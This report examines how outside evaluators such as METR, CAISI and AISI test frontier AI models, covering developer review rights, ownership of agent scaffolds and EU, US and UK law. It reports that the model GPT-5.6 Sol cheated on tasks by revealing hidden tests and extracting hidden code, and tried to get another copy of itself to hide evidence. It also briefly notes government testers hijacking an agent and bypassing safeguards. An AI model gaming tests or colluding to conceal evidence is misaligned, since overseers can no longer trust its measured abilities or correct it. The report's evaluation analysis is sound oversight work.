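METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which involved a partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts free access and tokens for these evaluations, but no payment.

METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The checklist was a set of questions for the developer about matters that METR couldn't test itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted: details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning,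 and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

The November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, one of which was that it had shared with METR any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. Such an assurance is an easy way to deal with a secret scaffold, because the developer doesn't have to hand anything over if it has nothing much better. But METR didn't verify the statement, and the word "drastically" is vague. A scaffold that tripled a model's success rate, as Larkfield's did, would surely qualify, but one that added ten percentage points might not, even though that could move a model across a risk threshold.

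The evaluation took two weeks, and much of that time passed before METR had a final, working model. METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft for review on November 14. Even if an NDA gives an evaluator every tool it asks for, the tools are of limited use when the evaluator has only two days to use them on a working model.

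OpenAI supplied more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire on risk and provided a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Such a guide could help, because METR had earlier found its own connection to Codex rough. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, against 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. But METR's report on Sol doesn't describe the guide or give a separate result for Codex, so readers can't tell how much the guide helped.

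### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found it very hard to say how capable Sol was because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

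| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The reason lies in how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

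*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, and *b* controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. Rearranging gives *h* = *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*b*).

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing in three and cheating in three. With *b* set to 1 and all other tasks ignored for simplicity, counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives a rate of four out of seven and a horizon of about 21 hours. Counting them as successes gives 70% and 37 hours, more than three times the first estimate. With Sol, the cheating affected several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and discarding those attempts left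 METR with no data on those tasks.

METR didn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the published estimates alone aren't enough to check it.

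A second team would need the transcripts first, because people can disagree about what counts as cheating. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read them and decided that 14 were real cheating. Counting the cheating as success raised the time horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For Sol, the same choice made more than a twentyfold difference. With the transcripts, a second team could classify the disputed runs itself and see whether it got a number nearer to 11 or to 270.

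The second team would also need the settings, including the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR believes both can affect how often a model cheats. A model that read a certain file may have misunderstood the task if the instructions never ruled that out. If the instructions clearly forbade it, reading the file reflects worse on the model's behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

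The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outsiders who investigate misbehaving AI agents should be able to run the models involved and see complete transcripts or environments. Even if OpenAI agreed to full publication, a published transcript would reveal the task, and a developer could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. METR could avoid this by instead showing the transcripts to a few other evaluators under an NDA.

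METR's own security rules also make its work harder to check. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation can see a non-public model's replies, and everyone refers to the model by a codename. METR's agents are public, but for each evaluation it makes a secret copy of their code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. The public code may therefore differ from the version that produced a result. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets, but they mean that even METR's other researchers can't casually look over a colleague's evaluation.

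### The right to review a report

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol under what it calls a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve each report. This kind of pre-publication review gives a developer the right to read an evaluator's report before release and require removals. METR could freely publish the parts of the Sol evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

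Some of the most important parts of the Sol report are of this kind. OpenAI told METR that its monitoring had caught the model misbehaving inside the company, and METR took some reassurance from that. If METR had found the same incidents alarming, OpenAI could have stopped it from explaining why. The time horizon is different because anyone with access to the public model and suitable tasks could measure it independently.

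METR defends the arrangement, arguing that developers should be able to share technical details with an outsider in confidence, and that it's reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would look only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or lead to any other change it considered problematic.

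The contents of the Sol report support this account. OpenAI approved text describing record levels of cheating, concealed misbehaviour, and attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A company using the review to protect its reputation would probably have removed those passages first. The three redactions that Sato listed for GPT-5 also look like ordinary trade secrets. Still, an informal understanding gives METR little protection if a future finding is more damaging, and readers have to take METR's word about what OpenAI removed. METR acknowledges this and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

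METR obtained better terms for a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies answered questions about their internal use of AI and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. However, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could leave silently at any point before approving any of it for release. METR would mention a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

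METR acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its reporting. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A developer can therefore influence a report without any power to approve it, because the evaluator hopes to be invited back. The better terms did not become METR's standard. In the Sol evaluation, about three months after the exercise's assessment period, OpenAI again had to approve the report.

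Brundage and colleagues suggest a fairer division, in which a company would have a structured chance to correct factual errors but the auditor would control its own conclusions. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full text. This would help most when a redaction hides something important, because someone outside the evaluation could compare the two versions. A regulator would first need a right to the full report, and a contract between METR and OpenAI can't grant that right unless OpenAI agrees.

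### What is public about CAISI's and AISI's agreements

METR is a private organisation, so its contracts don't show what governments have agreed to. A public evaluator may have more bargaining power, and it has legal duties that METR doesn't. The American center made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, which set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The institute would also do joint research with the companies, and it planned to give feedback on safety together with its British counterpart.

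In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST says that developers often supply models with weaker safeguards or none, and that evaluators from across government may take part in tests. The agreements presumably let CAISI share at least some access with other agencies, which would be a wider group than METR allows for a non-public model. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions agent scaffolds, ownership of transcripts or a developer's right to review reports.

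AISI's terms are at least as obscure. The British government has published broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these describe general aims for cooperation and don't set detailed terms for testing a particular model. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations across the field usually take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

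CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance, and access to its safety monitoring models and "other bespoke tooling". Anthropic gave the US and UK governments access to its models at several stages of development and to the classifiers that detect attempts to bypass its safeguards. Developers will evidently lend a public evaluator private software under a voluntary agreement. But AISI used this material to test safeguards, and the tooling may not have included a scaffold for measuring how well a model can hack.

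The companies were willing to publish findings from this work. CAISI's researchers found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's agent software, which OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. The researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a way round them that worked across many kinds of request. CyberScoop learned of these results from the companies' blog posts. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to publicise flaws they had dealt with, so the posts don't show whether either government could have published the findings against a company's wishes.

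## Who owns tools built for public evaluators

An evaluator that can't borrow a good scaffold from a developer can write its own, pay a contractor to write one, develop one with a partner, or buy a finished product. Its rights in the scaffold then depend mainly on who wrote the code and who paid for the work. The rules on government purchases don't help with a scaffold like Larkfield's, because the evaluator only borrowed it. The evaluator's rights go no further than its agreement with Larkfield.

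### Code written by government staff

In the United States, copyright doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs. If CAISI's engineers wrote a scaffold and released it, anyone in the country could copy, change or sell it, and CAISI couldn't use copyright to make them share their improvements. CAISI could also keep the scaffold secret, since that doesn't require copyright. The US government may claim copyright in other countries, so a foreign institute would want written permission. The rule applies only to federal employees, so copyright can protect code written by staff at most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which companies and universities run.

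In Britain, the state owns the copyright in what civil servants write at work, known as Crown copyright, so outsiders need a licence to use it. AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. People who improve Inspect don't have to publish their changes, so Larkfield could build its memory component on Inspect and keep it secret.

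AISI gave up that control but gained many more users and contributors. AISI says more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code by June 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. Outside contributors to open-source projects usually keep the copyright in their code, so the Crown probably no longer owns all of Inspect, but the licence gives everyone the same permissions anyway.

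In June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems a serious evaluator needs around a framework like Inspect. It covers writing tests, isolating untrusted code, managing requests to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and running the largest open models on supercomputers. AISI links to its code only where a public version exists. For the rest, another institute can write its own version from the description but won't have AISI's exact set-up.

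### Who paid for a contractor's code

Government data rights are the rights a government gets to use, change or share software made or supplied under its contracts. In the United States, civilian agencies such as NIST follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the Pentagon has its own supplement with finer categories of rights.

A Pentagon official must first decide whether the software is commercial. Under *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), software is commercial if it has uses outside government and its owner has sold or licensed it to the public, or offered to. Software also counts if it will be on sale by the delivery date or needs only minor changes to meet the contract. For commercial software, *Subpart 227.72* of the Pentagon's rules gives the government only the licence rights that ordinary customers get. An office that buys Claude Code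 therefore starts with Anthropic's usual terms and has to negotiate for anything more.

For other software, the government's rights depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights, which let it use, change and publish the software for any purpose and allow others to do the same. If both sides paid, it gets government-purpose rights, which let it use the software freely within government but share it outside only for government purposes. These rights normally become unlimited five years after the contract is signed.

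If the contractor paid for all of a tool's development, the government gets only restricted rights. By default, these allow use on one computer at a time, but evaluators often run many attempts in parallel. An agency may transfer the program to another agency without the owner's permission, but it must notify the owner and destroy its own copies, so the two agencies couldn't run the same test at the same time. The government can ask for broader rights, but the contractor doesn't have to grant them.

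Officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of the software that they can practicably separate, such as a single subroutine, so one scaffold can contain parts with different rights. Under this test, work that a contractor charges to general overhead counts as privately funded, even though companies often recover some of their overhead through government contracts. A contractor that wants to keep control of a new component therefore has a reason to charge its development to overhead rather than directly to the contract.

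Federal research programmes for small businesses are an exception to the funding test. Even if the government paid for all the work, it must protect software from these programmes for 20 years unless the parties agree on another period. Many companies that build hacking agents are small, so an evaluator should check which programme paid for a tool before assuming it can publish the code.

The Trump administration is rewriting all these rules. Since February 2026, new Pentagon contracts have followed the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which covers software and technical data in a single clause but keeps the same categories. It also gives the government unlimited rights in test data when the contract specified the test as part of the work. That would help an evaluator that pays a contractor to run a test and later wants to publish the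 transcripts, except for any system prompt that belongs to a developer.

### A planning module for an older scaffold

Suppose a fictional security company called Brindle has spent its own money on a scaffold with a loop, a memory component and some hacking tools. It has never offered the scaffold to the public. A Pentagon testing office pays Brindle to add a planning module that divides a long attack into stages. While doing this, Brindle also writes a new search function for the memory and charges half the cost to the contract.

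| Rights | Part of the scaffold | Run | Change | Publish | Give to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Planning module | Yes, on any number of machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government-purpose | New search function | Yes, throughout government | Yes | Not for five years | Yes, for a US government purpose and under an NDA |
| Restricted | Older loop, memory and tools | On one computer at a time | Yes, but the new version is also restricted | No | Only with Brindle's permission |
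| Ordinary commercial licence | The whole scaffold, if Brindle puts it on sale | As the licence allows | As the licence allows | Usually not | Usually not |

Secrecy law and export controls can still forbid publication or sharing that these rights would allow.

The office can publish the planning module it paid for, but a second team couldn't repeat the test with the module alone, because it needs a loop to carry out its plans. The team could try to connect the module to Inspect's loop if they knew how it exchanges information with the rest of the scaffold. The government gets unlimited rights in any manual the contract requires, so the office should insist on one that explains this exchange. *Subpart 227.72* also suggests open, modular designs as an alternative to buying a contractor's source code.

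Sharing with an ally leads to a similar problem. "Government purpose" includes transfers by the US government to foreign governments, so the office could give the search function to AISI for a joint test. Using it later for a purely British test would be harder to justify. The office couldn't give AISI the older loop without Brindle's consent. The Pentagon may show a foreign government some privately funded technical data for evaluation, but it has no such exception for restricted software. Without Brindle's consent, AISI would receive the planning module and the search function but not the loop needed to run them.

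Brindle could also change the office's rights by putting the scaffold on sale before delivery. If the planning module counted as a minor modification, the whole product might then be commercial, and Brindle's public licence would cover a module the government had paid for. The office can avoid this by agreeing on a separate licence for the module at the start. Alternatively, it could give Brindle a scaffold that its own staff had written and pay for improvements, because the government gets unlimited rights in a contractor's changes to government-supplied software.

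### The same contract at a civilian agency

NIST would probably use the standard civilian clause, *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014), which gives the government unlimited rights in anything first produced under the contract. Those rights would cover the planning module and probably the search function, since the clause has no government-purpose category for work with mixed funding.

Unlimited rights normally include publication, but under an exception in the clause, Brindle can claim copyright in the new software if NIST agrees in writing. NIST could then still run, copy and change the software, but could no longer distribute copies to the public. An official who saw the request as a formality could easily give away the right to publish a scaffold that NIST had paid for.

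Brindle could also withhold its entire older scaffold, but it would have to supply a description of what the software does, without the source code or algorithms. NIST can prevent this withholding by adding an optional paragraph that requires delivery. It could then run the software on the computers it was acquired for, modify it and share it with support contractors, but not publish it. Another optional paragraph lets officials inspect withheld software at the contractor's premises for up to three years after they accept the finished work. An evaluator could use the inspection to check a claim that the older scaffold was privately funded.

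NIST might never receive even the planning module if the contract doesn't list it as a deliverable. Under Subpart 27.4 of the FAR, a data rights clause covers what the government may do with software but not what the contractor must deliver, so the contract has to list the deliverables separately. An evaluator would want the list to include the prompts, configuration files and test logs as well as the program.

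If Brindle mistakenly delivers the older scaffold without a restrictive label, the civilian clause gives the government unlimited rights in it. Brindle normally has six months to ask for permission to add the label, but the label can't undo any disclosure NIST has already made. If NIST doubts that a label is justified, it can ask Brindle to defend it within 60 days.

The clause also lets the contractor use, sell or publish what it produces unless the contract or the law forbids this. This is a sensible way to encourage companies to work for the government on most software, but it is dangerous for a secret test because the contractor could sell the task environment to a developer, which could train a model on it. Agencies have had a stricter clause for "special works", which restricts what the contractor may release and can require it to hand over the copyright. According to PilieroMazza,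 a law firm, the FAR rewrite kept this clause but removed the instructions on when to use it, so officials who need a test to stay secret now have to think of the clause themselves.

If an agency copies software beyond what its licence allows, the copyright owner can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get an order to stop the copying, according to the government's *FAR Overhaul* text. This might let an evaluator finish an urgent test while the licence is in dispute. The rule covers patents and copyright but not trade secrets, so it wouldn't excuse an agency that revealed one.

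### Joint work under a CRADA

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a US federal laboratory do research with an outside partner without buying anything from it. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and software, but only the partner can contribute money. Because a CRADA isn't a purchase, the usual data rights clauses don't apply, and the parties negotiate who may use the software.

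The statute behind CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, treats information from a partner differently from information the project produces. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from the partner, and this duty has no fixed end. The laboratory may agree to keep results of the joint work secret for up to five years after they were developed, but only if they would have been a trade secret or confidential had they come from the partner. The protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

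If Larkfield brought its memory component to a CRADA with NIST, NIST would have to protect it for as long as it remained secret. If NIST's and Larkfield's engineers then found a new way of summarising long conversations that doubled the model's success rate, the law would let NIST agree to keep that finding confidential for up to five years. That is a long time in AI, given that OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT five years before December 2026. NIST could instead insist on a limit of a few months or on publishing at once.

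A CRADA is therefore a good way to borrow a secret tool, but a poor way to get one that other evaluators can use, unless the partner agrees to release it. CAISI has a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, signed CRADAs with organisations that supported its AI Cyber Challenge and barred them from competing.

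### Terms of the British, American and EU programmes

In November 2024, AISI offered bounties for new tests and for agent scaffolds that improved planning, coding and task execution, and it was willing to buy or license the scaffolds. Buying the copyright would let AISI publish a scaffold, while a licence might only let it run the code. AISI wanted each scaffold as an Inspect solver, the component that controls how a model attempts a task. This reduced the risk that a good scaffold would score badly because it was poorly connected to the test.

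AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test. At that rate, a scaffold that took 1,000 hours to build, or about six months for one engineer, would cost £100,000 to £200,000, which AISI could easily afford. Finding engineers who know what to build is probably a bigger obstacle to copying a developer's scaffold than the cost.

AISI also pays companies for longer projects. PublicTechnology reported in 2024 that AISI had given a contract worth almost £460,000 to Pattern Labs, a security company later renamed Irregular. Pattern Labs had to deliver code for new attacks on AI systems and for defences against them, along with sets of harmful requests that models should refuse. Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract for research and evaluations in July 2025, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*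 (2025).

Public descriptions of the two contracts cover the work and the price but not ownership. Under British law, a contractor owns the copyright in its code unless it agrees otherwise, even if the government paid for the code. Under the government's usual terms for such purchases, the buyer owns new material and gets a licence to use the supplier's older material. If AISI used those terms, it could publish the new attack code but might still depend on the supplier's existing tools to run it.

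In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale was the first outside company authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. The two would develop tests together in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale AI said developers could have their models tested once and choose whether to share the results with a network of national institutes.

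The announcement therefore covered who would see the results but not who would own the tests. Code that the institute's employees wrote would have no US copyright, while Scale could own what its staff wrote. Ownership took on practical importance in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's rivals might reasonably hesitate to send an unreleased model to a company that Meta partly owns. To move the tests to another contractor, the institute would need rights in Scale's share of the code.

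The EU AI Office also relies on contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six lots. Five covered risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The European Commission's standard service contract gives the EU ownership of work produced specifically for it, plus a licence to use any older material the contractor includes. Under those terms, the AI Office could own a new planning module outright and give it to national regulators, but it would still need to check the licence for the contractor's older scaffold around it. The standard contract requires the contractor to list its older material, which makes this check easier.

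DARPA went furthest towards making its contractors' tools public. Its AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes, including $2 million for each of up to seven finalists. To accept that money and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its systems under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks after the event. US prize law doesn't let the government take rights in a competitor's work without written consent, so DARPA made consent a condition of the prize. It also required finalists to hand over all the code needed to build and run their systems, and could publish the code itself if a team failed to.

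The condition worked, and all seven teams released their systems. Four did so on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The other three did so later. The systems were also worth having, since together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

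The teams had to release only what they had made for the competition. The rules exempted outside commercial products and any intellectual property that existed before the competition began in March 2024. The exemption for commercial products covers models such as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each of these companies gave the finalists $350,000 in credits. Anyone can now copy the teams' scaffolds, but the scaffolds still depend on those companies' models.

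The first exemption probably made the condition easier to accept, but it would also limit what a public evaluator could get from a leading developer. Larkfield could enter a similar competition with the scaffold its engineers had already spent months improving, publish the small part it added for the event, and keep the rest secret.

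## What governments can demand and what they must keep secret

A government can't force Larkfield to reveal its older scaffold by offering a prize, but it might be able to with a legal order. Of the three governments, only the EU has given its AI testers the power to demand things from developers, and that power may not cover scaffolds. All three must protect the secrets that developers share with them.

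| Government | Can its testers order a developer to hand over a scaffold? | What protects the developer's secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Uncertain. They can demand information and access to a model. | The AI Act's confidentiality rule, backed by officials' general duty of secrecy |
| US | No | A criminal law that binds federal employees, and an exemption from freedom of information law |
| UK | No | The law of confidence, and exemptions from freedom of information law |

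In 2026, the US government also began to keep more of its own testing secret, whether or not developers wanted it to.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, require a developer to supply the documents it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to check its compliance. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, these documents include a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model. If Larkfield had used its private scaffold in those evaluations, the AI Office could ask how the scaffold worked, what budget it had and how much it raised the score.

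METR had to accept OpenAI's word that no secret tool would have drastically improved performance. A developer that gave the AI Office a false answer would risk a fine, but even a true and complete description of a scaffold would not give the Office a working copy.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do this when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.)

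Lawyers could read that phrase broadly or narrowly. The broad reading counts a scaffold as one of the "tools" through which testers reach a model. The article's purpose supports this reading, since an evaluation with a poor scaffold could miss the risk that the AI Office is investigating. An annex to the Act also lists the tools a model can use among the factors the Commission should consider when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

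On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only ways to access the model, and Larkfield's memory component is a separate program. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, and according to its introduction, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components. Larkfield would argue that a scaffold is such a component. The fine for refusing access also applies only to the model, and courts are usually reluctant to interpret a rule broadly when it carries a penalty.

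The narrow reading is probably the safer guide for a tool that only Larkfield's security engineers use. The broad reading is more persuasive if Larkfield used the scaffold to produce results it sent to the AI Office, because nobody can check those results without the scaffold.

Officials could more easily obtain a scaffold that Larkfield sold together with its model. The two would form an AI system, and Article 75 gives the AI Office supervisory powers over a system when the same company makes both parts. Those powers come from EU product law, which lets officials obtain technical information and embedded software if they need it to check compliance. The powers are of little use for obtaining an internal tool that is never sold.

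The AI Office has been able to use Articles 91 and 92 since August 2, 2026. Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects outside experts. Those rules could specify where the AI Office keeps a borrowed scaffold and who may open it. They can't widen the power the Act grants, so they couldn't extend it to scaffolds if Article 92 covers only models.

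### Confidentiality and fines under the Act

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act, including contractors who run tests, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

Deletion could leave a second team unable to repeat a test, as with Anthropic's terms for federal agencies. The AI Office could argue that it needs the scaffold for as long as it supervises the model, but Larkfield would have a good counterargument based on the words "strictly necessary". Agreeing before the test on how long to keep the material would avoid this dispute.

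Article 78 doesn't stop the AI Office from publishing its conclusions, such as a score. A journalist who wanted the transcript could apply under the EU's separate rules on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. If release would harm public security, the Commission must refuse without weighing the public interest.

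Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. This power also applies from August 2, 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

### Elicitation in the EU's Code of Practice

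The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on elicitation.

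Signatories promise to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and to minimize the risk of under-elicitation. Their tests should match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model and the way the model is likely to work in practice, including its scaffold and tools. If Larkfield planned to sell its scaffold, it would have to test the model with an equivalent scaffold.

The code makes the developer, which owns the best tools, responsible for using them. The developer's report to the AI Office should include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests. These samples might help officials notice a fault like OpenCode's cut-off replies, but officials can't tell from a few transcripts whether a better scaffold would have doubled the score.

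The code also requires testing by qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources. The code doesn't specifically guarantee them internal scaffolds, so Larkfield could claim that an API and a week of technical support were adequate.

Researchers who study a model after its release get something close to the safe harbour that American researchers have asked for. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

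### Voluntary testing and the Trade Secrets Act

American developers give CAISSI access voluntarily, and no law entitles it to their scaffolds. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. It required developers of very large models to report the results of their safety tests, but not to hand over their tools. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government can still put pressure on a developer by other means, as it did with export controls in June 2026.

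The U.S. government's duty to keep companies' information secret is much firmer than its power to demand it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information learned on the job, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and the employee must be fired. Prosecutions are rare, but an official unsure whether a prompt is confidential would have little reason to risk disclosing it.

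The Act doesn't cover most contractors, so an agency that lets one use Larkfield's scaffold has to rely on an NDA. Larkfield couldn't sue under the Act, but it could ask a court to block an unlawful release, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). In some cases, the Constitution might also entitle it to compensation.

### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

A rival could use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask CAISSI for Larkfield's system prompt. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as other confidential commercial information it obtained from a person or company.

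Until 2019, many courts treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

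*Argus Leader* probably changed less for AI testing than for other fields. The federal appeals court in Washington already had an easier confidentiality test for information that companies supplied voluntarily, which is how CAISSI gets nearly everything. Larkfield's system prompt would easily qualify as confidential under either test. An agency can't avoid FOIA just by signing a contract, but since *Argus Leader* an NDA has been useful evidence that the government promised privacy.

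The score is harder to withhold as a commercial secret, because CAISSI produced it rather than obtaining it from Larkfield. A transcript contains both kinds of material. FOIA requires an agency to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so CAISSI might have to remove the prompt and release the commands. Larkfield could object that the commands reveal the method in the prompt, which would sometimes be true.

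An exemption normally lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't require it to. Here the Trade Secrets Act removes most of that choice, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. If officials conclude that Larkfield's scaffold is exempt, they generally can't publish it, even for the public's benefit, without Larkfield's consent or another law that authorizes the release.

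### British exemptions for confidence and security

AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it, but several exemptions could allow it to refuse a request for Larkfield's scaffold.

Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. The Act has no separate public interest test for this exemption, though the law of confidence allows some disclosures in the public interest. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests. AISI can rely on section 43 only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

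The difference matters for testing agreements. In a 2006 case about a contract between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal decided that a public body doesn't "obtain" a finished contract from the other side, because both sides agree its terms. AISI would therefore struggle to withhold a whole agreement with Larkfield under section 41. It could rely on section 43 instead, but it would have to explain why the public shouldn't know, for example, whether Larkfield can remove passages from AISI's reports.

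Two further exemptions protect security. Section 24 applies where national security requires secrecy, and it includes a public interest test. Section 23 has no such test and covers anything that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so a hacking test that AISI designed with the centre's help could be exempt even if it contained nothing sensitive.

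An official who leaked intelligence used in a test could face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act 1989. That Act doesn't protect ordinary commercial secrets, so Larkfield would usually have to sue for breach of confidence or contract.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

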